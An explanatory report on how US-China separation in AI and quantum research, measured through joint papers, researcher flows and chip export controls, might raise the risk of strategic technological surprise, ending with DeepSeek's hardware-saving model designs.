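# Separation of US and Chinese AI and quantum research, and the risk of strategic surprise

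## What the claim says and what would count as a decisive surprise

China and the United States publish more scientific research than any other countries, and for almost forty years after 1979 their scientists worked together more and more. Since the late 2010s those ties have weakened. American and Chinese researchers write fewer papers together, fewer Chinese students enter American graduate programs in sensitive subjects, and the US government restricts the sale of advanced computer chips to China. Analysts use the term decoupling, or separation, for this reduction in research collaboration, movement of people and technology trade between the two countries. Separation can be partial, and it can go much further in one field than in another.

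Some analysts think separating US and Chinese research is dangerous because each country will know less about the other's laboratories. One country might then make a breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) or quantum technology that the other does not foresee and cannot match in time. Quantum technology here means computers, sensors and communication links that use the physics of single particles. The analysts' argument has four steps, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow.

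1. The two countries are cutting their ties. This is the easiest link to check, because joint papers, student visas and chip sales all leave records.
2. The cuts hide work, or send it down different paths. Researchers who no longer share projects lose sight of each other's unpublished results. They also lose tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by working together and can rarely get from papers. And engineers who cannot buy the usual tools may invent others.
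3. A hidden advance stays unmatched for some time. That time has two parts: how long the rival takes to notice, and how long it then needs to catch up.
4. The leader can turn the lead into lasting power over the rival before the lead runs out.

People easily overestimate how likely a chain like this is when they hear it as a story. Suppose, for illustration, that separation is certain and that each remaining link has an even chance of holding once the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has a one-in-eight chance of holding. But the claim is also that separation makes the bad outcome more likely than it would otherwise be. If separation doubled the chance that an advance stays hidden and changed nothing else, it would double the chance of the bad outcome, even if that outcome remained unlikely. So someone can accept the claim and still think the outcome improbable, or think the outcome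 quite likely but deny that separation has much to do with it.

### Who makes the claim

Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, made an early version of the claim in January 2020. In Axios' *The stakes of a swift U.S.-China decoupling*, Sacks said that a true separation, one that left the United States with no visibility into Chinese technology, could be "really dangerous". (Visibility here means how much one country's researchers and officials know about the other's current work and capabilities.) Sacks named gene editing and AI as fields where "completely different paths" could have dire consequences for humanity. This version already covers both hidden and diverging work, but its warning is about the extreme case of losing all visibility.

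Five years later, *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) stated the claim more fully, in a paper for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors restraint in US foreign policy. Simon and Wagner argue that separation leaves the United States less aware of where Chinese technology is heading and so heightens "the risk of strategic surprise". Much of their argument depends on China's rise. When China trailed, the United States missed little by not knowing what Chinese laboratories were doing, but Chinese authors now publish more than American ones, and the lost access includes access to leading research.

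The loss is also uneven in their account. Chinese scientists still read open American publications, while American scientists lose the joint projects that used to give them an early look at Chinese results. Chinese scientists also publish more of their work in domestic journals, most of which are in Chinese. So Simon and Wagner worry much more about the United States being surprised than about China being surprised. They count papers, and the step from fewer joint papers to less awareness is an inference, though a reasonable one.

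Others say much the same more briefly. A policy note from the Quincy Institute (2025), which Simon wrote with Applebaum, urges American researchers to stay engaged with China "to avoid potential technological surprises". Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy, in CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, report that one reason for renewing the two governments' science agreement was to keep the United States from going blind to Chinese science. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

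These writers warn of surprise, but the full chain requires more. The Quincy Institute paper's example of a technological surprise is a sudden Chinese advance in automation, materials or process efficiency that disrupts supply chains and catches American firms unaware. That would hurt, but it would not give China lasting power over the United States.

The idea of lasting power has a different origin. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials in the Biden administration grew more concerned about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work) after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The idea of "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in their circles. It held that whoever built such AI first would seize lasting dominance. The policy that followed was to slow China down. The first half of the four-link chain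 therefore comes from people who want more exchange and the second half from people who mostly wanted less, and few of them argue for the whole chain.

The opposing view is that separation slows a rival and protects a lead. In *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”*, Bateman (2022) describes a "restrictionist" camp that sees the technology relationship as zero-sum and tilted toward Beijing, and wants to curtail it while there is still time to prevent Chinese dominance. Skeptics of joint research, whose case appears in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), add that collaboration benefits China more than the United States and that China may shut Americans out anyway as it gains competence.

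Both sides could be right about the mechanism they describe. Separation might reduce the number of Chinese breakthroughs while raising the share that come without warning. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that experts have not settled. In November 2026, Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?* still presented opposing answers.

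### From the 1979 agreement to the 2024 one

On January 31, 1979, weeks after the two countries opened diplomatic relations, President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was the first major agreement between the two governments, and the United States wanted it partly to counterbalance the Soviet Union. The agreement provides a framework for some 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements, in fields from agriculture to nuclear fusion, but does not itself require any particular research.

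Joint research between the US and China grew slowly at first and then very fast. According to Simon and Wagner, the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors rose at double-digit rates each year between 2005 and 2017. CSIS notes that in 2015 Chinese scientists overtook British ones as the most frequent foreign partners of American researchers.

Bateman dates the US government's interest in separation to the mid-2010s. He writes that it first took shape in President Obama's second term and led to much more action under President Trump. In 2015, China began its Made in China 2025 program, which aimed for leadership in ten industrial sectors and less dependence on foreign technology.

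The best-known American measure is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in late 2018 with the stated purpose of countering economic espionage. Simon and Wagner write that in practice it focused heavily on universities, and that investigators often pursued errors in grant disclosures where they had no proof of stolen technology. The department ended it in 2022 after widespread criticism, though many scientists of Chinese origin still describe a climate of suspicion. The Initiative cannot explain the whole decline in joint work, since the number of joint papers peaked in 2017, before it began. In 2020 a presidential proclamation also barred graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that Washington linked to military research.

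Separation extended to hardware in October 2022, when the Biden administration imposed broad export controls (legal limits on selling or transferring specified goods, software or knowledge abroad) on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer describes the strategy that developed around these controls as using chips as a chokepoint to slow Chinese AI.

The US-China science agreement was due to expire in August 2023, was kept in force by six-month extensions, and lapsed on August 27, 2024. On December 13, 2024, the State Department announced a five-year renewal on much narrower terms. McKenzie (2024) reported in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* that the new version covers only basic research and excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies. These include AI and quantum computing, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. updates science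 pact with PRC to reflect security threats*. The new version also applies only to work between the two governments in the hard sciences, whereas the earlier one also covered universities and the social sciences. University scientists may still collaborate, but without the agreement's explicit cover.

In August 2026, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported on a draft US rule that could sharply restrict federally funded research with China (*Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling*). Critics warned of a "near-complete decoupling".

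These measures had different effects. For AI, the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US-China Decoupling in AI* (2025) distinguishes three dimensions of decoupling: collaboration, dependence and divergence. The China Initiative reduced collaboration, while chip controls reduced dependence by taking away a supplier. Divergence may follow when the two research communities stop using the same tools. There is at least some official concern about this. Mike Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, noted in The Washington Times (2025) that export controls may be driving Chinese engineers toward alternative methods.

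### What makes a technological surprise strategic

Many inventions are surprising, but few affect the balance of power. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) make the most useful attempt to distinguish those few in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. They define a strategic technological surprise as an unexpected technological development that overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and forces a major response. They base this definition on four criteria drawn from past cases.

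The first is who causes the surprise. A rival state can cause a strategic surprise by acquiring a capability that shifts power, even if the United States already has it. Such surprises are often intended, but they don't have to be. Allies can also cause strategic surprises, and some technologies are so disruptive that it hardly matters who introduced them.

To count, the surprise must also affect a decision maker responsible for overall policy. Experts may have known for years. Officials can miss a development because the warning came too early, it looked improbable, it did not suit their agenda, or they were busy with something urgent. This is how an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek could shock Washington in January 2025 while most AI researchers took it calmly. This criterion complicates the claim about separation, since ties between scientists help only if what they learn reaches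 officials.

The third criterion is that the development must disrupt at least one domain deeply enough to upset its equilibrium and standard practices. Weapons of mass destruction are the clearest case, because their mere existence makes adversaries redo their plans and alliances.

Finally, a surprise is strategic if it warrants a major shift in policy or resources in response. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that this makes the label "a somewhat discretionary decision". A government that panics over a modest advance can turn it into a strategic surprise by its own reaction, so a count of strategic surprises partly measures how nervous governments are.

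Surprise can also come at any stage of a technology's life. The table gives the six stages, with examples from the same paper.

| Stage | What catches decision makers out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | A discovery overturns accepted science | Cold fusion, had it worked |
| Timing | A foreseen technology arrives early | A code-breaking quantum computer within the next couple of years |
| Application | Someone finds a new use for a known technology | Hobby drones that soldiers in Ukraine use to spot for artillery and drop grenades |
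| Diffusion | A technology spreads faster than norms and standards can follow | Smartphones and large language models |
| Secondary effects | Consequences appear much later, often in another field | The printing press; asbestos |
| Compounding | Several technologies combine | The internet, once people had personal computers and smartphones |

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one that can break widely used public-key encryption in a practical amount of time. Most specialists expect one eventually, so it could surprise people only by arriving early.

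Separation mostly affects surprises of emergence and timing. Joint projects show researchers what their counterparts have found and how close they are to the next step. They would have revealed very little about how soldiers would use a camera drone. Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that unplanned applications and long-run disruption now pose greater risks than failing to forecast a particular advance. If they are right, separation worsens what is probably the smaller part of the problem.

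### A surprise is not yet a decisive lead

A decisive lead is a technological lead large and long-lasting enough for its holder to gain lasting power over a rival before the rival can match or offset it. The Hoover definition of strategic surprise does not require such a lead. The improvised roadside bombs of Iraq and Afghanistan, for example, met every criterion for a strategic surprise but shifted the balance of power on the ground only "temporarily". Such bombs had existed for centuries, but insurgents used them in ways that American planners had not expected. By Langan Riekhof and Lin's account, they shaped the war, arguably kept US forces there years longer, and forced the military into expensive new countermeasures.

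A lead can also be decisive without being a surprise. A country might watch a rival's lead grow for years and still be unable to close it for lack of chips, money or skilled people. Better visibility would not help much in that case. The claim about separation concerns a decisive surprise, meaning an advance that a rival fails to foresee and that gives the country that made it a decisive lead. Evidence that one country was surprised, or that one country is ahead, establishes only half of this.

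There are serious doubts about whether AI can produce a decisive lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line, that competitors will replicate whatever the leader builds, and that even the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage, so a lead of a few months helps them little. But the same article quotes Carlos Perez, a director at the security firm TrustedSec, who says that outsiders have limited visibility into China's unreleased models and that the true gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Any argument that relies on leads being short is therefore uncertain too.

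The Hoover paper says, almost in passing, that surprise from the emergence of a technology is "less likely given today's information environment and open innovation system". This is the paper's most telling remark for the claim about separation. The Hoover Institution's summary of the paper adds that many surprises now come from civilian laboratories and companies, often in the open record from the first day. This reassurance depends on the record staying open, and separation would make it less open.

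It is less clear how much separation would weaken early warning. The warning signs that Langan Riekhof and Lin have in mind are academic papers, patents and international commercial activity, and Americans can read a Chinese paper that has no American co-author. Fewer joint papers would therefore do limited damage by themselves. The damage would be much greater if scientists also published less, published where foreigners do not look, or stopped reading each other's work.

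## Measuring how far research and talent have separated

How far the United States and China have separated in research and talent depends a lot on what one counts. American and Chinese researchers write about a fifth fewer papers together than they did in 2017, and because China publishes far more than it did then, joint papers now make up a much smaller share of Chinese research. Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 are still there, but fewer new ones seem to be coming.

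### Joint papers and collaboration intensity

The simplest measure is the number of papers with at least one author in each country. It suits the concern about surprise fairly well, because each joint paper means someone in the United States saw some Chinese work before it was published. But the count omits the work each country does without the other. If Chinese output doubles while the number of joint papers stays the same, the share of Chinese work that American co-authors see halves.

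The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, adjusts for this with a measure called collaboration intensity. As its researchers explain in The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* (2025), they divide the joint papers of countries A and B by an average of the two countries' outputs:

intensity = C / √(R_A × R_B)

Here C is the weighted number of joint papers in a year, and R_A and R_B are the total outputs of the two countries. The square root of R_A times R_B is their geometric mean, which ASPI prefers to the ordinary average because it keeps one very productive country from dominating the result. Multiplying the share of A's papers that are joint by the share of B's papers that are joint, then taking the square root, gives the same result.

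The weights discount papers on which the two countries play a small part. ASPI takes its method from Leydesdorff and Park's *Full and Fractional Counting in Bibliometric Networks* (2016). For a paper with n authors, of whom n_A work in country A and n_B in country B, their default weight is

weight = 2 × n_A × n_B / (n × (n − 1))

A group of n authors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and n_A × n_B of those pairs join countries A and B. So the weight is the fraction of author pairs that join the two countries. A paper by one American and one Chinese author has a weight of 1, and adding three German authors would lower it to 0.1.

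Leydesdorff and Park discuss two other weights. One divides n_A × n_B by n², which gives between a quarter and a half of the default score. The other divides it by n − 1, which works for individual authors but can mislead for whole countries, because a paper by five Americans and five Chinese would count as almost three papers. The level of intensity depends on such choices, so intensity is better for tracking one pair of countries over time than for judging whether they collaborate a lot.

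A hypothetical example shows how far intensity can diverge from the raw count. Suppose joint papers fall by 20 percent, Chinese output doubles, and American output and the average weight of a joint paper stay the same. Intensity then drops to 0.8 / √(2 × 1), or about 0.57 times its original value, a fall of about 43 percent. If the number of joint papers had not changed, intensity would still have fallen by 29 percent. More than half of the decline therefore comes from the growth in Chinese output.

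| Measure | Change in the example |
|---|---|
| Joint papers | −20% |
| Share of American papers that are joint | −20% |
| Share of Chinese papers that are joint | −60% |
| Collaboration intensity | −43% |

The share of Chinese papers with an American co-author seems the most relevant of these measures to the risk of China surprising the United States, because it measures how much Chinese work an American took part in. Intensity combines this share with the share of American papers that have a Chinese co-author, which makes the loss look smaller. The number of joint projects also matters, because a well-connected scientist can learn about a whole field from one project.

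### What the databases show

Simon and Wagner's main figures, from the US National Science Foundation, show that papers with both American and Chinese authors peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 in 2022, a drop of 18 percent. The pandemic could explain part of this, since China kept its borders largely closed until 2023. But data from the company Clarivate show a similar decline between 2017 and 2024, so joint work did not recover once travel resumed. Over the same period, American scientists published 21 percent more joint papers with the European Union and nearly twice as many with India, so they were not retreating from foreign partners in general.

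ASPI looked at more than 7 million papers in 74 critical technologies from Clarivate's Web of Science database. By its count, US-China collaboration peaked in 2019. The two-year difference is unsurprising because ASPI covers only technical fields and weights each paper by its mix of authors. After adjusting for output, ASPI finds that collaboration is falling back toward its 2005 level. The United States is still China's largest research partner, but much of the adjusted decline comes from China's growth, as in the example above. China's share of papers in the data rose from 13 percent to nearly 40 percent over the two decades.

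ASPI attributes the downturn to American security policies, notably the China Initiative. These policies probably caused some of the later decline. But papers often appear years after researchers agree to work together, so even a peak in 2019 partly reflects choices made before the Initiative. For the same reason, current counts do not yet show the full effect of recent restrictions. Simon and Wagner therefore call publications a "lagging indicator" and expect further decline.

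China also needs foreign partners less than it used to. According to Simon and Wagner, the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from more than 35 percent in 2000 to less than 18 percent in 2023. Some of the decline in joint work would have happened regardless of US policy.

The decline varies greatly by subject. Simon and Wagner used the Scopus database to compare the topics of joint papers over ten years. Joint work on advanced neural network applications fell by 53.64 percent and on advanced wireless communication by 53.54 percent, while work on genetic associations and epidemiology rose by 77.78 percent. They conclude that the two countries are deliberately separating in the fields that matter most for security.

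Their own list only partly supports this. Joint work on a method of water treatment fell by 45.83 percent and on urban transport by 45.74 percent, and neither is an obvious military secret. Joint work on topic modeling, an older technique for sorting texts by subject, fell by about half, perhaps because researchers everywhere moved on to newer methods. The total number of papers on each topic would help show whether collaboration fell or the topic itself declined. Interest in neural networks is hardly declining, so the raw fall in joint work on them probably understates the separation.

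Two estimates of the US share in China's international research collaborations are hard to reconcile. ASPI writes that US scientists took part in nearly half of these collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by 2025. Simon and Wagner write that just over 16 percent of China's international papers had an American partner in 2017. ASPI's narrower range of subjects may explain some of the threefold difference between the 2016 and 2017 figures, but probably not all of it.

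The 16 percent is also hard to reconcile with other figures. If 55,000 joint papers were 16 percent of China's international papers, China must have published about 344,000 international papers in 2017. Yet according to the Clarivate data in Times Higher Education's *Will the US meltdown propel China into global scientific leadership?*, only 20 percent of just over 700,000 Chinese papers in 2023 had a foreign co-author, or about 140,000. Databases differ in size, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The 16 percent may be a share of all Chinese papers in 2017, including those with no foreign author, but this can't be confirmed from the sources. The drop ASPI reports, from about a half to about a quarter, is the safer guide to the trend because it compares two years within one dataset.

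### AI research was already diverging

All of these figures compare the present with a peak in the late 2010s. Whether the two countries were growing closer in AI until then depends on the baseline. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses as its baseline how much the two countries would have worked together if partners had been chosen at random.

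The study uses almost 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. It builds two networks of countries for each year. One links countries by the number of papers their researchers wrote together, and the other by how often papers from one country cite papers from another.

Large countries have many joint papers simply because they are large. In 2021, for instance, Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia wrote only 52. But France was involved in almost 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations and only 5 percent of Italy's, so the smaller number reflects the closer tie. To allow for this, Gallo and colleagues used a null model, meaning a version of the data in which only chance is at work. They generated 500 random networks for each year. In these networks every country keeps, on average, its real number of partner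 countries and its real total of joint papers, but everything else is as random as those two conditions allow. (In mathematical terms, they chose the probability distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies both conditions.) They then compared each real link with its average in the random networks:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

A z-score above 2 means that two countries collaborate clearly more than chance would suggest, and a negative score means that they collaborate less.

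The scores for the United States and China were below expectation, and they fell further below it between 2000 and 2021, for both joint papers and citations. The raw numbers kept rising over the same period, but more slowly than the two countries' overall international activity would predict. Since 2008, no other pair of countries has written more AI papers together. Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other null models and got the same result.

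Relative separation in AI began well over a decade before the China Initiative and the chip controls, so those measures cannot have started it. They may have deepened it, but data ending in 2021 provide little evidence of whether they did.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is specific to the United States and China. Gallo and colleagues found that the countries with the most AI papers were mostly diverging from one another. Within the European Union, too, the most productive countries drifted apart while drawing closer to smaller neighbors, even though no security policy keeps French and German computer scientists from working together. Large research communities may find it easier to staff a project at home or to attract partners from smaller countries. In addition, a z-score measures how unlikely a shortfall is to occur by chance, not how large it is.

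*The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, 2026) reports a more recent analysis of 1.4 million Web of Science publications by Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney. Zhang found that the US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has since declined. Gallo and colleagues found that the number of joint papers was still rising up to 2021. Both results can hold, since a share can fall while the count rises, and the studies used different databases.

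A later measure comes from papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important yearly meetings in AI. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* found that 141 of 5,290 papers from NeurIPS 2025, or less than 3 percent, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. If each country contributed to two fifths of all the papers, which is a rough guess, then about one in fifteen of its papers had a co-author at an institution in the other country.

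The one-in-fifteen figure is compatible with impressions of both close and distant ties, and choosing between them is partly a matter of judgment. WIRED presented it as evidence of continuing ties, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the magazine that the two AI ecosystems are "inextricably enmeshed". A NeurIPS spokesperson added that students and advisers often keep working together long after the student has left. However, Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University who served as a NeurIPS communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that he sees "very few, if any," collaborations between the two countries.

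For comparison, Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports on an early 2026 index of AI research that puts international collaboration at 29.9 percent. AI researchers in general still often work across borders. The index also describes mainland China's research as the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covers a wider range. If so, Chinese researchers mostly work on questions that Americans also follow, which is weak evidence against the idea that separation has already led them to pursue different ones.

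The balance of AI research between the two countries has changed faster than the ties between them. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analyzed every paper accepted at NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and found that China had become the largest contributor. According to The Wire China, Tsinghua University in Beijing replaced Google as the top institution. The American share of AI research is therefore shrinking, and Americans without Chinese contacts miss more of it than before.

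### Researchers who stay and researchers who no longer come

Papers record only part of what researchers know. A paper on a new way of training an AI model will describe the method that worked, but rarely the attempts that failed, the early signs that a training run was going wrong, or the reason the team dropped a promising idea. People who worked in the laboratory know these things, and this tacit knowledge spreads mainly when they move to other jobs.

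It is therefore good news for the United States that most leading Chinese researchers have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up an earlier sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 were working at American institutions in 2019 and had taken their first degree in China, a rough sign of origin. Six years later, 87 were still working at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries.

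Of the 87, 41 work for companies and 40 are professors. The rest are finishing doctorates or hold postdoctoral posts.

The 87 percent figure is close to the older norm. Nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years, according to *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). With only 100 people in the sample, 87 percent and 90 percent are statistically indistinguishable. So several years of visa trouble, investigations and tension did not produce a mass departure from this group. Its members had strong publications, and many now hold senior jobs, so they may have had more reason to stay than a typical graduate student.

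The few who left matter out of proportion to their number. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China, and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. One person with his experience may transfer more know-how than hundreds of joint papers.

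New arrivals are a different story. Sheehan and Zhuang note that in 2019, 59 percent of the researchers in the NeurIPS sample worked in the United States and 11 percent in China. A repeat of the study for 2022 put the shares at 42 and 28 percent, and more researchers of Chinese origin were choosing to stay in China. The trend has since continued. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports on a newer study by the think tank Carnegie China, in which the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025. The American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent. (The 2022 figures differ slightly between the studies.)

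These findings are compatible because the United States keeps most of its existing researchers, while the number of leading researchers grows mainly in China.

The number of new Chinese graduate students entering sensitive science and engineering programs in the United States fell from more than 30,000 a year in the early 2010s to fewer than 20,000 by 2023, according to Simon and Wagner. Chen (2026) writes in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* that Chinese student numbers are still falling steadily. A computer scientist at a leading public university told The Wire China that it is now very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities.

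Simon and Wagner write that since 2018 more Chinese students and scholars have returned from the United States than have left for it, for the first time since the 1980s. They call this a reverse brain drain, but part of it may simply reflect the fall in departures. When fewer students leave, those returning from earlier, larger groups can outnumber them even if no individual has become more likely to return.

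Simon (2026) argues that officials in Washington are asking the wrong question when they ask whether American universities trained China's experts, because decades of exchange also let the United States attract and keep many of the best. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that American technology companies still rely heavily on engineers from China.

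The flows also affect what each country knows about the other. Returnees bring China first-hand experience of how American laboratories work. The United States gets the equivalent only from people who have recently worked or studied in Chinese laboratories, and fewer of them are arriving. The 87 who stayed are a great asset, but their direct experience of Chinese research is becoming outdated.

China has also restricted travel. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging leaders of AI companies from visiting the United States and its allies without urgent reason. Those who went had to announce their plans beforehand and tell officials afterward whom they had met. The AI company DeepSeek reportedly collected some employees' passports. Officials had several motives, including the fear that travelers would reveal confidential information about Chinese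 progress. They seem to believe that foreigners can learn things from conversations that they would not learn from papers.

### Whether open sources can replace personal ties

Simon and Wagner make the strongest claims for the value of personal ties. They argue that regular contact between project leaders, besides giving an early look at Chinese results, often reveals more about Chinese capabilities than intelligence collection does. This is plausible, but their examples are general. For instance, they say that American and Chinese laboratories exchanged methods for 3D-printing light alloys, and that this helps American aerospace firms anticipate Chinese advances. They do not name an advance that the Americans learned of early as a result.

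In AI, at least, Americans can learn from Chinese research without co-authoring it, because they can read what Chinese researchers publish. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, together with detailed technical reports. DeepSeek described a design that reduces the computing and memory a model needs. Other Chinese companies, such as Z.ai, then adopted it, and American engineers could read the same description. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models have already changed practices across the industry.

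American companies may well be more secretive than Chinese ones about frontier AI. Chan testified that they have pulled back from sharing their leading research, and most of their best models are available only as a paid service. Chinese researchers probably have more trouble seeing what American companies are doing with the most advanced models than the other way round. Simon and Wagner's view that the United States is more likely to be surprised may still hold for materials or manufacturing.

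Citations are a partial measure of whether researchers in each country read the other's work. Gallo and colleagues found that citations between the two countries and joint papers both fell further below expectation. If open literature fully made up for lost contact, citations might have held up even as joint papers lagged. However, the measure combines citations in both directions, so it cannot show whether Americans overlook Chinese papers, Chinese researchers overlook American ones, or both. The total number of citations still grew, and citations miss what an engineer learns by downloading a Chinese model and studying how it works.

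Joint projects can reveal results earlier than published papers do. Suppose a Chinese group gets an important result in January and posts its paper in September. An American co-author would know about the result eight months before readers of the paper, and without the joint project that warning would be lost. In AI, the delay is usually short because researchers often post papers before journal review. In slower fields it can run to years, so ending joint projects there loses more warning. Readers would never learn of a result that the group kept secret permanently, but a group planning to do that would be very unlikely to take on an American partner.

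Personal ties seem most useful for learning what is neither secret nor written down, such as which experiments failed, what a laboratory plans to try next, and which impressive-looking group nobody in the field trusts. Such knowledge helps people judge whether a surprising paper is real. It is also what suspicion destroys first, because informal conversations can stop without anyone banning them. Ren told The Wire China that people now worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Another American professor, whose work is entirely public, said he is very careful around Chinese colleagues because "everyone tends to overreact" to stay safe. These are individual impressions, but there is no good data on informal conversations, and counts of joint papers would miss their loss altogether.

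Language is a smaller obstacle than it was, because software now translates technical Chinese well. But readers still have to know which journals to check and which of thousands of papers deserve attention, and a Chinese-speaking colleague can help with that. Many of the researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample could do so. However, in a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them, which gives them good reason to let their Chinese contacts lapse.

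News can also travel through third countries. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel were drawing closer in AI research to both the United States and China. An American who works with a laboratory in Paris may hear about Chinese research there. This route is less dependable because some American allies have been cutting their own ties with China. The Strategist reports that UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main research funder, spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022.

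The case for relying on open sources is therefore strongest in AI, but only as long as Chinese researchers keep publishing where foreigners look. That could change quickly. In March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to a broad US government database of sanctioned entities, and its rules appeared to exclude Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime. Four days later the organizers reversed the rule, apologized, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

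By then the China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. Even after the apology, the association, which has great influence over Chinese scientific careers, said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assesses scientists. It also approached the organizers of Chinese AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive.

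One Chinese scientist, a former area chair at NeurIPS, told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. If the best Chinese AI work moves to domestic conferences, Americans could still find and translate much of it, but they would see it later and would no longer meet the people who wrote it. Over the next few years, where Chinese researchers send their best papers will probably be a better measure of how much Americans can see of Chinese research than the number of joint papers.

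## Tracing how chip restrictions change research

Limits on chips can separate two research communities even when their scientists still read each other's papers. Engineers who cannot buy enough of the fastest chips have to redesign AI models and the software that runs them to get more out of the hardware they have. If the shortage lasts, they turn to domestic suppliers, whose chips need different programming tools. People with plenty of hardware may then misjudge what these engineers can do, because they base their estimates on the hardware they would need themselves.

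The best-documented case is DeepSeek, which published both its methods and details of its hardware. Many outsiders misjudged DeepSeek's engineers, who redesigned their software around limited chips. The switch to other chip suppliers came later and is still incomplete.

### The chips DeepSeek had

Training a large language model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do quickly. Slow arithmetic, too little memory, slow memory, or slow communication between chips can each hold up the work.

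DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 GPUs from the American company Nvidia. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's leading H100 chip that complied with US export rules until Washington tightened them in October 2023. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's own account of its hardware, lists what Nvidia had cut. The links between GPUs in the same server carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, and the chip was slower at the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations. The paper mentions no cut to the chip's memory or to the low-precision arithmetic that matters most for AI. So the rules mainly slowed communication between chips.

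The rules also limited how many chips DeepSeek could use. It designed a network for up to 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000, because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints".

### How V3 and R1 saved resources

When a model writes text, it keeps numbers about every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) so that it need not compute them again. This store grows with the length of the text, and fetching it from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. V3 shrinks the store with a technique called multi-head latent attention. It compresses the long list of numbers h that represents a token into a much shorter list c, and expands c again when it needs the token's "keys" and "values", the numbers it uses to relate tokens to each other:

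c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c

The model learns the tables W₁, W₂ and W₃ during training. For each token, it has to store only c and a few numbers that encode the token's position. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from the American company Meta. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes about 9 gigabytes in V3 and 66 in Llama. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory in total.

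V3 saves computation with a design called mixture of experts, in which much of the model consists of small networks called experts. A router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert handles every token. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. This comparison somewhat favors V3, since Llama uses all its parameters for every token and other companies also build mixtures of experts.

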